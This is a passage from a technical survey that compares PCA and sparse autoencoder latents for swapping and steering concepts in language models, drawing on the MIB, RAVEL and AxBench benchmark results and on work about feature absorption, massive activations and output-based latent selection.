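| Language | Llama-3.1 | 57 (53) | 57 (55) | 64 (58) | 57 (47) | 70 (63) |
| Carry | Gemma-2 | 44 (32) | 44 (32) | 43 (33) | 35 (29) | 35 (31) |
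| Carry | Llama-3.1 | 56 (37) | 55 (38) | 58 (47) | 45 (35) | 65 (54) |
| MCQA answer | Gemma-2 | 96 (57) | 90 (73) | 99 (84) | 100 (61) | 97 (95) |
| MCQA answer | Llama-3.1 | 99 (65) | 99 (80) | 100 (86) | 100 (77) | 100 (94) |
| MCQA position | Gemma-2 | 81 (52) | 65 (51) | 84 (63) | 77 (44) | 93 (77) |
| MCQA position | Llama-3.1 | 74 (53) | 65 (58) | 73 (66) | 68 (46) | 91 (77) |

MIB's summary ranks SAE features last. This matches the best-layer results on MCQA, except for a tie with PCA on one variable. It also matches the results on ARC, a harder set of multiple-choice science questions, where PCA scored 98 and the SAE 89 for Gemma-2's answer variable. It doesn't match the results on the six city attributes. At the best layer, the SAE scored higher than PCA on four attributes, the same on one and lower on one. Averaged over layers, it scored higher on all six, but by only one to three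 points.

Differences that small are weak evidence at a single layer. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, not counting any variation from retraining the mask. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports single runs, as MIB does, but repeated one MCQA test three times and found a spread of ±0.9 points. The consistent direction of the layer averages is better evidence for the SAE than any one result, although neighbouring layers and related attributes are not independent tests.

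On MCQA, the ranking depends on how we combine the scores from different layers. PCA averaged 87.5 over the four best-layer scores, and the SAE averaged about 80. Over all layers, the SAE leads by about 66 to 57. The best-layer score measures whether a method can find the variable at any layer. The average over all layers measures how widely the method works, but it includes layers where the tested tokens may not yet hold the variable.

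The full-replacement column also affects what PCA's best results show. Replacing the whole activation scored 100 for the MCQA answer in both models, so the test evidently didn't penalise edits at those layers for changing too much. The scores of 96 and 90 on Gemma-2 therefore measure whether each method could transfer the answer, not whether it could isolate it. The position variable is a harder test, because full replacement reached only 77 and 68. PCA beat those scores by four and six points, while the SAE fell below them in both models.

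### Why the two benchmarks disagree

MIB and RAVEL use different language models, SAEs and selection rules, and they treat the reconstruction error differently, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause. Their results still allow a rough test of three possible explanations.

**The selection rule.** If the classifier caused PCA's poor result in RAVEL, MIB's learned mask should help PCA more than it helps the SAE. On continent, country and language alone, the SAE led PCA by about 11 points in RAVEL. In MIB, its average lead at the best layer was less than three points for Gemma-2 and under half a point for Llama-3.1. PCA also beat full replacement on five of the six layer averages in MIB, whereas it had scored slightly worse than full replacement in RAVEL. These results roughly match the prediction, although the two benchmarks use slightly different scores.

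The mask probably helps PCA because it can leave out a leading component that carries several attributes, even if that component predicts the target well. It can also select very few components, whereas every PCA selection in RAVEL was a large edit.

SAEs seem to benefit from masks too. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, replaced RAVEL's classifier with a trained binary mask. Korznikov and colleagues tested ordinary SAEs on city facts with a learned mask, and these scored about 20 points higher than the SAE in the original RAVEL, which scored 52.8 for cities. If making no intervention scores nearly 50 on their test as well, their SAEs with random decoder directions achieved between a third and a half of the ordinary SAEs' gain over that baseline.

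The SAE's design also affects the size of the edit. *AdaptiveK* (2025) tested an SAE that varies the number of active latents with the complexity of the input. Its Cause score on RAVEL was 0.6, about double that of other SAEs with similar sparsity. Some of the others matched or exceeded its overall score, but only with more than 1,000 active latents. The low Cause scores in the original RAVEL may therefore be due more to the particular SAE tested, and to how few latents changed, than to SAEs in general.

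**The reconstruction error.** RAVEL drops the SAE's reconstruction error, which could in principle damage every answer. On the city data, four of the SAE's Iso scores were above 91, even though every one of those trials replaced the real activation with a reconstruction. Since the model's accuracy was 97.1% to begin with, dropping the error can't have lowered Iso by more than about six points on those attributes, or the overall score by more than about three.

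MIB keeps the base input's reconstruction error, which protects the control answers but prevents even a complete latent swap from reproducing the counterfactual activation. This would lower the SAE's score most on tasks where large edits do well. The Gemma-2 results are consistent with this, since the SAE scored 90 on the MCQA answer and full replacement scored 100. But the Llama-3.1 SAE scored 99 on the same variable, so the limit doesn't always matter. Swapping every latent on Gemma-2 while keeping the base error would show what causes the gap. If accuracy stayed near 90, the cause would be the error, and if it rose to 100, the mask would have failed to select latents that were available.

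PCA fitted to n activations can return at most n − 1 components once the mean is subtracted. MCQA has only 110 training examples. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a more efficient way to locate variables, repeated MIB's MCQA test on Gemma-2-2B and, in the run it details, selected 219 components for one variable and 246 for the other. The fit must therefore have used more than 110 activations, presumably including those from the counterfactual prompts. Even so, a few hundred components would cover only part of a 2,304-dimensional space.

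This restriction could explain PCA's weak layer averages on MCQA. If PCA had a complete set of components, a mask could select all of them and match full replacement. PCA's average for the answer variable was below that of full replacement in every model: 57 against 61 for Gemma-2, 65 against 77 for Llama-3.1, and 22 against 35 for Qwen-2.5. Having too few examples to train the mask is a less likely cause, because masks trained on the original coordinates with the same data averaged 84, 86 and 46 for these models. The small dataset did not limit the public SAEs' dictionaries, because the SAEs had already learned their directions from general text. Qwen-2.5 had no SAE entry.

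The restriction can't explain why PCA did better at the best layers of MCQA, since it puts PCA at a disadvantage. It also can't explain the SAE's small lead on city attributes, because MIB supplies 100,000 training examples for that task, enough for PCA to find a complete set of components.

*PLOT* repeated the MCQA comparison, and its results give some reason to trust PCA's lead. A mask on principal components averaged 85.7%, compared with 75.6% for a mask on SAE latents. Most of the difference came from the answer variable, where PCA scored 94.4% and the SAE 79.9%. On position, they scored 77.0% and 71.3%, each with a spread of more than five points across runs. PCA's 16-point lead on position in MIB may therefore have been partly luck. That would leave its clearest advantage on the answer variable, where replacing everything also scores well.

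The selection rule probably accounts for most of the SAE's lost lead on city attributes. The error may explain some of PCA's wins on multiple-choice answers, and the small dataset probably explains why those wins don't extend to the layer averages.

### Later entries

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited researchers to improve on MIB's results. Only one team entered the part on causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. The simpler extension, orthogonal, passes the learned coordinates through tanh, which compresses each value to between −1 and 1. The non-linear extension adds a small neural network to the training stage.

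Both methods made clear gains over ordinary DAS on the city attributes in Llama-3.1. At the best layer, the orthogonal method scored 89 for continent, 79 for country and 79 for language, compared with 83, 64 and 70 for DAS. The non-linear method scored within one point of the orthogonal method on all three. Gains elsewhere were smaller. The orthogonal method and DAS both scored 65 on the carry variable, and the non-linear method raised the score on the position variable in Llama-3.1 from 91 to 94.

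Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible featurizer may itself compute the variable, a danger Sutter and colleagues demonstrated. The extra network operates only during training, which should reduce the risk, and the simpler method did about as well without it. The network's flexibility alone is therefore less likely to explain the gains. Arad and colleagues still want more controls before anyone concludes that the language model uses what these methods found.

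These results raise the known upper reference point for PCA and SAEs. The best SAE score for country in Llama-3.1 was 57, seven points below ordinary DAS and 22 points below the orthogonal method. Since the model allows a more accurate swap, at least some of the weakness of PCA and SAEs on this task comes from their directions or from the mask. DAS isn't a reliable upper limit on every task. On the carry variable in Gemma-2, it scored 35, while masks on PCA and on SAE latents both scored 44.

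*From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses an unsupervised method that divides activation space into regions and describes each with its own local directions, instead of using one set of directions everywhere. With a DBM mask to select among them, this method beat PCA and SAEs by 3 to 16 points on MIB's city attributes. On MCQA, it beat SAEs by up to 15 points, and it also beat PCA on Gemma-2. The paper took its PCA and SAE scores from MIB, so those baselines have the limitations described above, including the small number of PCA examples on MCQA.

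*Programmable Semantic Interventions* adds two useful controls to the benchmark. At each site, its own method uses a subspace of the same dimension as DAS's, and a random subspace of that dimension provides a lower reference point. MIB's PCA and SAE results have neither control. Their masks can differ in size, with 200 components selected in one case and 100 latents in another, and full replacement measures only the effect of changing everything.

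### Original coordinates and MLP neurons

In MIB, the mask on original coordinates had a higher layer average than PCA and the SAE on every variable in the table, and at the best layer it was never more than one point behind either. This is the strongest challenge to both methods in MIB. RAVEL provided weaker evidence of the same pattern, with a score of 52.2 for the original coordinates, because its mask was trained on interventions while PCA and the SAE relied on a classifier. In MIB, all three use the same kind of mask, so the result is harder to attribute to differences in supervision.

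This is surprising because nothing in the architecture favours these coordinates in the residual stream. One possible explanation is that the mask accounts for most of the result. PCA concentrates the variation in a few components, and the mask can only include or exclude each one whole, along with any unrelated concepts it carries. The original coordinates spread the same variation over thousands of dimensions, which gives the mask many more ways to assemble a useful edit. If so, randomly rotated coordinates should do about as well. A much worse result would mean that the original axes are special in some way.

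The result also depends on the selection method. In *PLOT*, which selects coordinates without gradients, principal components did better than original coordinates on MCQA. A basis that concentrates a variable in a few coordinates may help a method that tests coordinates directly, even if it doesn't help a method that trains a mask.

Arad and colleagues use "neuron" for any single dimension of a hidden vector, so their results for original coordinates don't directly support the renewed interest in neurons in late 2026, which concerns a different object. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a unit in the middle of an MLP, after the non-linear function. That function acts on each unit separately, which gives the units' axes a status that the residual stream's axes lack. An active MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation,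 to the residual stream. It therefore works much like an SAE latent whose decoder direction is part of the model itself.

The case for these neurons starts with doubts about superposition, the main reason for training SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examines InceptionV1, an image model whose apparently incoherent neurons helped persuade researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He attributes the apparent incoherence to architectural problems and weak tools instead. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. He calls the essay a working hypothesis about networks in general.

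Tigges and colleagues tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger language model than those in MIB. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers on each pass raised the language-modelling loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one computational role or one far more important than the rest. Written descriptions of the neurons could predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. The ablation result is evidence about what the model uses because it measures the effect on the output, while the descriptions mainly show what the neurons mean.

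*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output instead of only what activates them. In at most about 1% of the sampled cases, one neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still contribute different concepts on different occasions. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so facts were still distributed, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

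In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, but that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Successful steering is evidence that a vector is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but not that it is necessary for that behaviour or specific to it.

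RAVEL and MIB could test the neurons' specificity with a mask over them, but editing neurons at only one layer would not be a fair comparison with editing the residual stream. One layer's neurons determine only that layer's MLP update, while a residual-stream activation contains the updates from every earlier layer. If several layers contribute to "Europe", swapping the neurons in one of them might not change the answer, even if each neuron has a clear role. In a fairer test, the mask could select neurons from all layers up to the point of the PCA and SAE edits.

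## How fitting and selection decide the result

RAVEL and MIB ranked PCA and SAEs differently, partly because they used different methods to choose which coordinates to swap. Researchers first fit the components or latents to a collection of activations, then select the few that will represent the concept. How they do either step can largely determine the result of a comparison before anyone edits an activation.

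### The data behind the components

PCA gives different components for different data. Suppose half of the activations contain a concept and half do not. Let d be the difference between the two group averages, and N the covariance of everything else. The components are the eigenvectors of a matrix that depends on the data the researcher uses.

| Data given to PCA | Matrix |
|---|---|
| Activations from both groups | N + ddᵀ/4 |
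| Only the activations with the concept | N |
| The two group averages | ddᵀ/4 |
| Differences within pairs, mean kept | R + ddᵀ |
| Differences within pairs, mean subtracted | R |

Each pair has one activation with the concept and one without, and R is the covariance of all other differences between the two. R is 2N for random pairs and much smaller for pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept.

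Suppose d has length 2, and the largest unrelated source of variation is perpendicular to d and has a variance of 4. In the activations from both groups, the concept contributes a variance of 1, so the first component follows the unrelated variation. Random pairs raise the ratio of concept variance to unrelated variance from 1:4 to 4:8, but the first component still follows the unrelated variation. If matching the prompts cuts the unrelated variance to 0.5, the first component points along d.

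Subtracting the mean from the paired differences removes d and leaves PCA with only the unrelated variation. The researcher can avoid this by keeping the mean or by reversing a random half of the pairs.

General text is the hardest case because topic, grammar and position all vary, which makes N large, and because few tokens contain any given concept. If one activation in a hundred contains it, the factor of 1/4 in the first row falls to about 1/100.

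PCA on the two group averages gives d exactly, whatever N is. This is the same method as taking the difference in means, a common steering vector, except that the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Computing the averages requires labels, so PCA used this way is no longer unsupervised.

Centring matters for ordinary activations too. The mean cancels out of a swap, but it affects which directions PCA finds. Without centring, the matrix that PCA decomposes gains the term μμᵀ, where μ is the average activation. If μ is long, the first component points roughly along it, and the activations for Paris and Tokyo may barely differ in that direction.

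### A few very large dimensions

Even with centring, one direction can account for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Extreme values known as massive activations cause this. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), these values can be thousands of times the median. They occupy the same few dimensions whatever the input, and they appear at only a few positions, most often the token that starts the sequence or a delimiter.

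The same paper notes that zeroing even the largest few makes the model collapse. A researcher who ablated the first component at every position might therefore destroy the model's answers about continents and wrongly conclude that the component represents continents. Swapping the component's coordinate between Paris and Tokyo at the last token of the city's name would probably have little effect, since the coordinate should be nearly the same for both.

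Leaving out the first token helps in some models. Delisle and Tan found that it reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The share also varied by layer in Pythia-1.4B, from 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 to 11% at the final layer.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021), which studied how a few dimensions distort similarity between word representations, describes two older remedies. One removes the mean and the top d/100 components, which would be about 41 of the 4,096 in Llama2-7B. This is risky if the researcher fitted PCA to task prompts, because the leading components may then contain the concept. The other remedy subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If S is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations, a PCA swap in the rescaled coordinates changes the original activation to

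h′ = h_b + S P Pᵀ S⁻¹ (h_c − h_b)

Unlike an ordinary PCA swap, this edit can be longer than h_c − h_b. Rescaling therefore changes the size of the edit as well as the choice of directions. Full whitening would give every direction the same variance, so PCA could not rank them.

### Variance and causal importance

The effect of swapping a component depends partly on how sensitive the output is to it. Variance doesn't measure that sensitivity, so removing the extreme values doesn't make it a measure of importance.

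*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured how much variance lay along the direction a probe used to tell whether a statement was true. The share ranged from 0.5% to 17% across five tasks, so a concept can be readable even when its direction carries little variance. In the task with the lowest share, another direction, perpendicular to the probe's, carried 28%. The bound used earlier for dormant directions limits the cosine between the truth direction and the first principal component in that task to √(0.49/28.17), or about 0.13. A researcher who kept only the first component would have lost almost all of the truth direction. In another task, the truth direction carried more variance than any direction perpendicular to it, so no rule about leading components would suit all five tasks. These are probe directions, so the measurements don't establish that the model uses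 them.

### Splitting and absorption

SAE results also depend on the training data, the number of latents and the number active at once. Makelov and colleagues found that training SAEs on task prompts instead of web text made a large difference in the name-completion task. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that represent a word's first letter in Gemma-2-2B and compared hundreds of public SAEs with a linear probe. No SAE latent classified words as well as the probe did. SAEs with few active latents tended to have first-letter latents that were rarely wrong but missed many words, and SAEs with many active latents had the reverse problem.

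One reason is feature splitting, in which several latents divide a concept between them. In one SAE, separate latents responded to words beginning with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". If a concept is represented along a curved structure, each latent can also cover a different section of the curve. Splitting is fairly harmless if the researcher finds all the parts, but if the selection rule picks only one latent, the intervention will change only part of the concept.

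Feature absorption is harder to notice. It can occur whenever one concept implies another, as being Paris implies being in Europe. Suppose the model represents "Europe" and "Paris" along perpendicular directions **e** and **p** of length 1, and the activation at "Paris" is **e** + **p**. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- A Europe latent and a Paris latent are both active with value 1, so two latents are active and their values sum to 2.
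- A single Paris latent has the decoder direction (**e** + **p**)/√2 and the value 1.41, while the Europe latent stays silent.

Both reconstructions are exact, but training favours the second because it is sparser. The Europe latent is still active for Rome and Vienna, and its top examples all look right, but it now represents "in Europe, unless the city is Paris".

In the swap from Tokyo to Paris, the Europe latent is zero for both cities, so swapping it does nothing, and the researcher may conclude that the model doesn't use the continent when it completes the Paris prompt. Adding the Paris latent to the selection would remove Europe, but it would also remove everything else that latent encodes about Paris, and the answer to "People in Paris speak" might change. The edit would then look unspecific even though the model stores continent and language separately.

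Chanin and colleagues found a real case at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 is active on most words that begin with "s" but inactive on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to forms of that word, is active instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on the words that activate it, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe direction. Ablating latent 1085 harmed the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the probe direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

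"A Is for Absorption" reproduces absorption with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. The paper proves that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, and it reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested.

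It is less clear how often absorption affects concepts such as continents, because most of this evidence concerns spelling. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses India and Asia to explain absorption but measures it with first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts. *SAEBench* detects absorption from the directions of the latents, because the original ablation test works only in early and middle layers.

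This kind of absorption can't happen in PCA. A component's coordinate is a fixed linear function of the activation, so it can't reflect Europe for one city and omit it for another. Its weakness is that it also reflects overlapping concepts, as in the two-concept example.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), a large steering benchmark, showed the effect of these choices. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models, drawn from automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. Most methods received 144 labelled examples per concept.

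Detection measures how well a method's score separates texts with the concept from texts without it. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one poor rating lowers it sharply.

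| Method | How it chooses its direction | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None; uses instructions in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average with the concept minus average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Latent that best separates the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
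| LAT | First component of scaled differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | First component of the examples with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Probe | Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs did worse than the difference in means on both tests, and PCA did worst. In direct comparisons of steering, PCA beat the SAE for 43% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win.

The PCA entry used only the first component and was fitted only to texts that contained the concept. This is the second row of the earlier table, where the data don't include the difference between having the concept and lacking it. PCA might still find the concept, because tokens within a text vary in how strongly they express it. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they fitted PCA to all the examples instead, which suggests that unrelated variation dominated in both cases.

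LAT takes the differences between random pairs of activations, scales each difference to length 1, and runs PCA on the results. Without the scaling, this would give the same principal components as PCA on all the examples. LAT's small lead over PCA therefore probably comes from the scaling, which limits the influence of very long activations.

PCA on the two group averages gives the difference-in-means direction. With the right sign, PCA could therefore have scored either 0.105 or 0.239 in this benchmark, depending on which data the researchers gave it. The SAE scored 0.165, which lies between the two.

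Choosing SAE latents by how well they separated the labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe also detected concepts very well but steered poorly. The labels helped find latents that track the concept, but the model's output may depend on other latents.

The written descriptions were another weak point. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to descriptions that often concern single tokens and miss broader ideas. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They steered four models towards ten simple topics, such as coffee and chess, and compared methods at similar edit sizes. SAEs did worse than methods that read activations through the model's own vocabulary, probably in part because many SAE labels were wrong. They did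 not test PCA.

### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that mainly detect patterns in the input from latents that mainly promote certain output tokens. To find the tokens a latent should promote, they multiply its decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into token scores, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

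The output score then tests the latent directly. The researchers raise it sharply while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, with rank r and probability p among V possible tokens. The score is the increase in

(1 − r/V) × p

A latent that responded to the word "primary" had an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school" endlessly, as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent that promoted "hair" had a score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fairly coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Few latents scored highly on both detecting and promoting their tokens, which helps explain why better detection did not improve steering in AxBench.

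The researchers then repeated AxBench's steering test on the larger Gemma-2 model.

| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeat without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Repeat with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The final scores are about three times the original ones. The filter accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement at layer 20 and about 25% at layer 31. The rest appeared before any filtering, and Arad and colleagues suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge could explain it.

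The SAE results are hard to compare with those of the other methods. The difference in means scored 0.322 and 0.158, but those scores come from AxBench, not a rerun, and the SAE result at layer 31 exceeds 0.158 even without the filter. The filter also drops concepts whose latents score poorly, which should raise the SAE average, while the other methods' averages cover every concept. The results support the claim that output scores identify latents that steer well, but they don't support a firm ranking of SAEs against other methods.

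Steering with many latents at once can also reverse the ranking in AxBench. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested four statistical rules for choosing latents on three tasks in two models. All four beat the difference in means of the ordinary activations on five of the six task-model combinations. On Llama-2-7B, for example, choosing the latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples raised the success rate for sentiment to 59.7%, against 45.0% for the difference in means, with some loss of fluency.

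The statistical ranking was still far from ideal. Success usually levelled off or fell as the number of latents grew towards 1,500. The researchers also built 32 sets that each combined the top 50 latents with another 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of these sets beat the original top 100. A few might do so by luck, so this is modest evidence that better sets exist. Adding latents with similar decoder directions, which may be fragments of a split concept, gave mostly small improvements.

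### What discovery scores miss

Guo and colleagues' study of October 2026 addresses the same problem for ablation. In the "Turkish" example described earlier, ablating the top-ranked latent had little effect, but ablating the 23rd-ranked one raised the answer's probability from 0.349 to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the correct answer's probability. Ablating the same latent also raised the probability of the correct language on prompts about Lebanon and Italy, by about 0.014 and 0.007, while ablating the top-ranked latent changed it by less than 0.001.

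Guo and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the model, such scores cannot determine the effect of an edit. Suppose two coordinates are always equal on natural prompts, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, but editing it has no effect. This limitation applies to any score computed from natural prompts, including a correlation, a difference in averages or a probe's weight.

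Their alternative is to multiply the planned edit by the output's gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt. Across four models, this estimate correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17–35% for a probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the final token, so it predicted no change for latents that were inactive there, and the researchers counted those predictions as errors.

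They also selected sets of up to ten latents and ablated them on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights in all 28 combinations of model and task. They usually had larger effects than sets chosen by the original discovery scores too, but that advantage was not statistically clear. The gradient reliably estimates the effects of moderate edits only. When the researchers steered at five times a latent's maximum activation, the estimate was badly wrong for most latents.

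An intervention can have a larger effect on the answer without being a better test of a concept. Selecting latents for large effects may pick one that changes "Turkish" for reasons unrelated to Turkey's language, and can also exploit the cancelling effects described earlier. The comparison measured the size of the effect but not its specificity.

Massive activations can make large ablation effects misleading. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE latents by how much damage ablating each one caused. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained with a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Each SAE had reconstructed the dominant first component from a different group of latents, whose contributions in other directions cancelled out. Ablating one latent meant that these contributions no longer fully cancelled, which probably caused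 most of the damage.

The researchers then excluded every latent whose squared cosine with the first component was at least 0.01, which removed no more than 4% of the active latents. They tested the new ranking by patching five of its top 50 latents to switch the model between "is" and "are". For a patch to count as a success, the answer also had to stay the same when only a noun other than the subject changed.

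| Model | Original ranking | After the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% |

The SAEs were unchanged. Anyone who tested only the original ranking would have concluded that Pythia's SAE contained nothing useful for agreement. Gemma-2-2B, whose first component is less dominant, scored 64–65% either way.

### Whether a latent does the same thing each time

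A well-chosen latent may still have different effects in different prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026), Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. If the latent has a fixed effect, these changes should point in roughly the same direction each time.

The researchers started with latents that a learned mask had selected for swapping a city's country in Gemma-2-2B. Across three types of SAE, 10,632 of these latents had enough data to analyse, and only 25 of them had effects in one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects confined mainly to a few directions. Most of the others had no clear pattern.

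Latents involved in copying or following rules within a prompt were even less consistent, and only three of 239 had a single direction of effect. This is expected, because a latent that helps copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The model still relied on these latents. In a task that required matching trigger words to a label, ablating nine latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine similarly active ones left it at 93.6% on average.

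The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to facts. Removing "France" may favour "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another. Varied effects therefore don't show that a latent fails to represent its concept. They suggest, however, that an average over many prompts can hide strong opposing effects. The study covered one layer of one model and had no PCA baseline. Later layers process any edit differently in different contexts, so principal components might be just as inconsistent.

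The selected sets are also surprisingly large. For "country", the mask kept 12,900 latents in one type of SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and 2,828 in another. Results from sets this large provide little evidence about whether any single latent represents a country.

### Whether PCA has had the same effort

Researchers have put much less effort into selecting principal components than into selecting latents. AxBench tried one component per concept, and RAVEL selected components with a classifier, the kind of rule that Guo and colleagues found unreliable for predicting the effects of interventions. The studies that filtered latents by their output effects, excluded misleading ones or added similar ones did not try the same with principal components.

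The equivalent for principal components would take little computation. One backward pass gives the gradient g, and Pᵀg gives the output's sensitivity to every component. Multiplying each sensitivity by the difference between the two inputs' coordinates on that component estimates the effect of swapping it. For steering, a researcher could compute Arad and colleagues' output score for each component in both directions. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 components per layer, so there would be 4,608 candidates, compared with 16,384 latents in a typical SAE for that model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a two-stage rule that would be just as easy to apply to components. It keeps the 300 latents whose frequency of activity rises most on task prompts, then discards those that barely change the output. Components are almost never exactly zero, so the first stage could compare their average coordinates instead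 of how often they are active.

PCA might not gain as much from output-based selection as SAEs did. This selection works best when some candidates already change one concept without changing others, and a principal component that mixes several concepts will still mix them however carefully the researcher chooses it. The best evidence so far comes from MIB, where the SAE did only slightly better than PCA on city attributes when both used the same kind of learned mask.

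## Studies that edit one behaviour in depth

A study of a single behaviour can examine an edit more closely than a benchmark that applies one procedure to many concepts, including how large the edit was and what else it changed. A few such studies have applied both PCA and an SAE to the same behaviour.

### Swapping a name

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind on the name-completion task in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They ran Pythia-410M on sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is "Bob", and on copies with Bob's name changed to Vanessa. At layer 11, they swapped selected latents from the Vanessa run into the Bob run at every token, keeping the Bob run's reconstruction error. They then did the same with principal components.

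They measured success by the KL divergence between the edited output and the output for the Vanessa sentence, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They used an existing algorithm to order the swaps of latents or components so that each further swap usually brings the output closer to the target. They ran it separately for each method, on 50 prompts.

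It took fewer latents than components to bring the output equally close to the target, and the latent edits were smaller. The paper plots this advantage as curves but gives no single figure for its size. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have the same advantage, so sparsity seems to matter, not just having a trained dictionary.

The SAE's advantage over PCA must eventually disappear as more components are swapped, because swapping every principal component reproduces the Vanessa activation exactly, while swapping every SAE latent only approximates it. The sparser SAEs in the study reconstructed activations less accurately, and swapping their latents ended farther from the Vanessa activation.

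The researchers used the same model, layer, prompts and ordering algorithm for both methods, and gave PCA as much training data as the SAEs. They did not fix the edit norm, but they plotted the divergence against it, so a reader can compare the methods at equal norms. They also did not match the number of candidates. An SAE's dictionary can be several times larger than the set of principal components, which gives the ordering algorithm more to choose from.

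They also fitted PCA to general text, where unrelated variation is largest. Components fitted to name-completion prompts might have needed fewer swaps.

The edits aimed to reproduce the whole output for the Vanessa sentence, so the test had no control questions. Bob and Vanessa differ in gender, first letter and many other ways, and an edit scored best when it transferred all of these differences. The result therefore shows how compactly each method captures the difference between two runs, but not whether either method isolates a concept.

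Even without any intervention, SAEs represent activations more compactly than principal components do. Delisle and Tan reconstructed activations from nine models using 64 numbers per token, once with the 64 leading components after the first and once with an SAE that had 64 active latents. The components left 34–74% of the variance unexplained, and the SAEs left 12–32%. The gap exists partly because an SAE can use different latents for each token. Letting PCA choose its 64 components separately for each token closed 23–57% of the gap. Swapping latents should therefore have a larger effect per coordinate than swapping components, whether or not the latents correspond to concepts.

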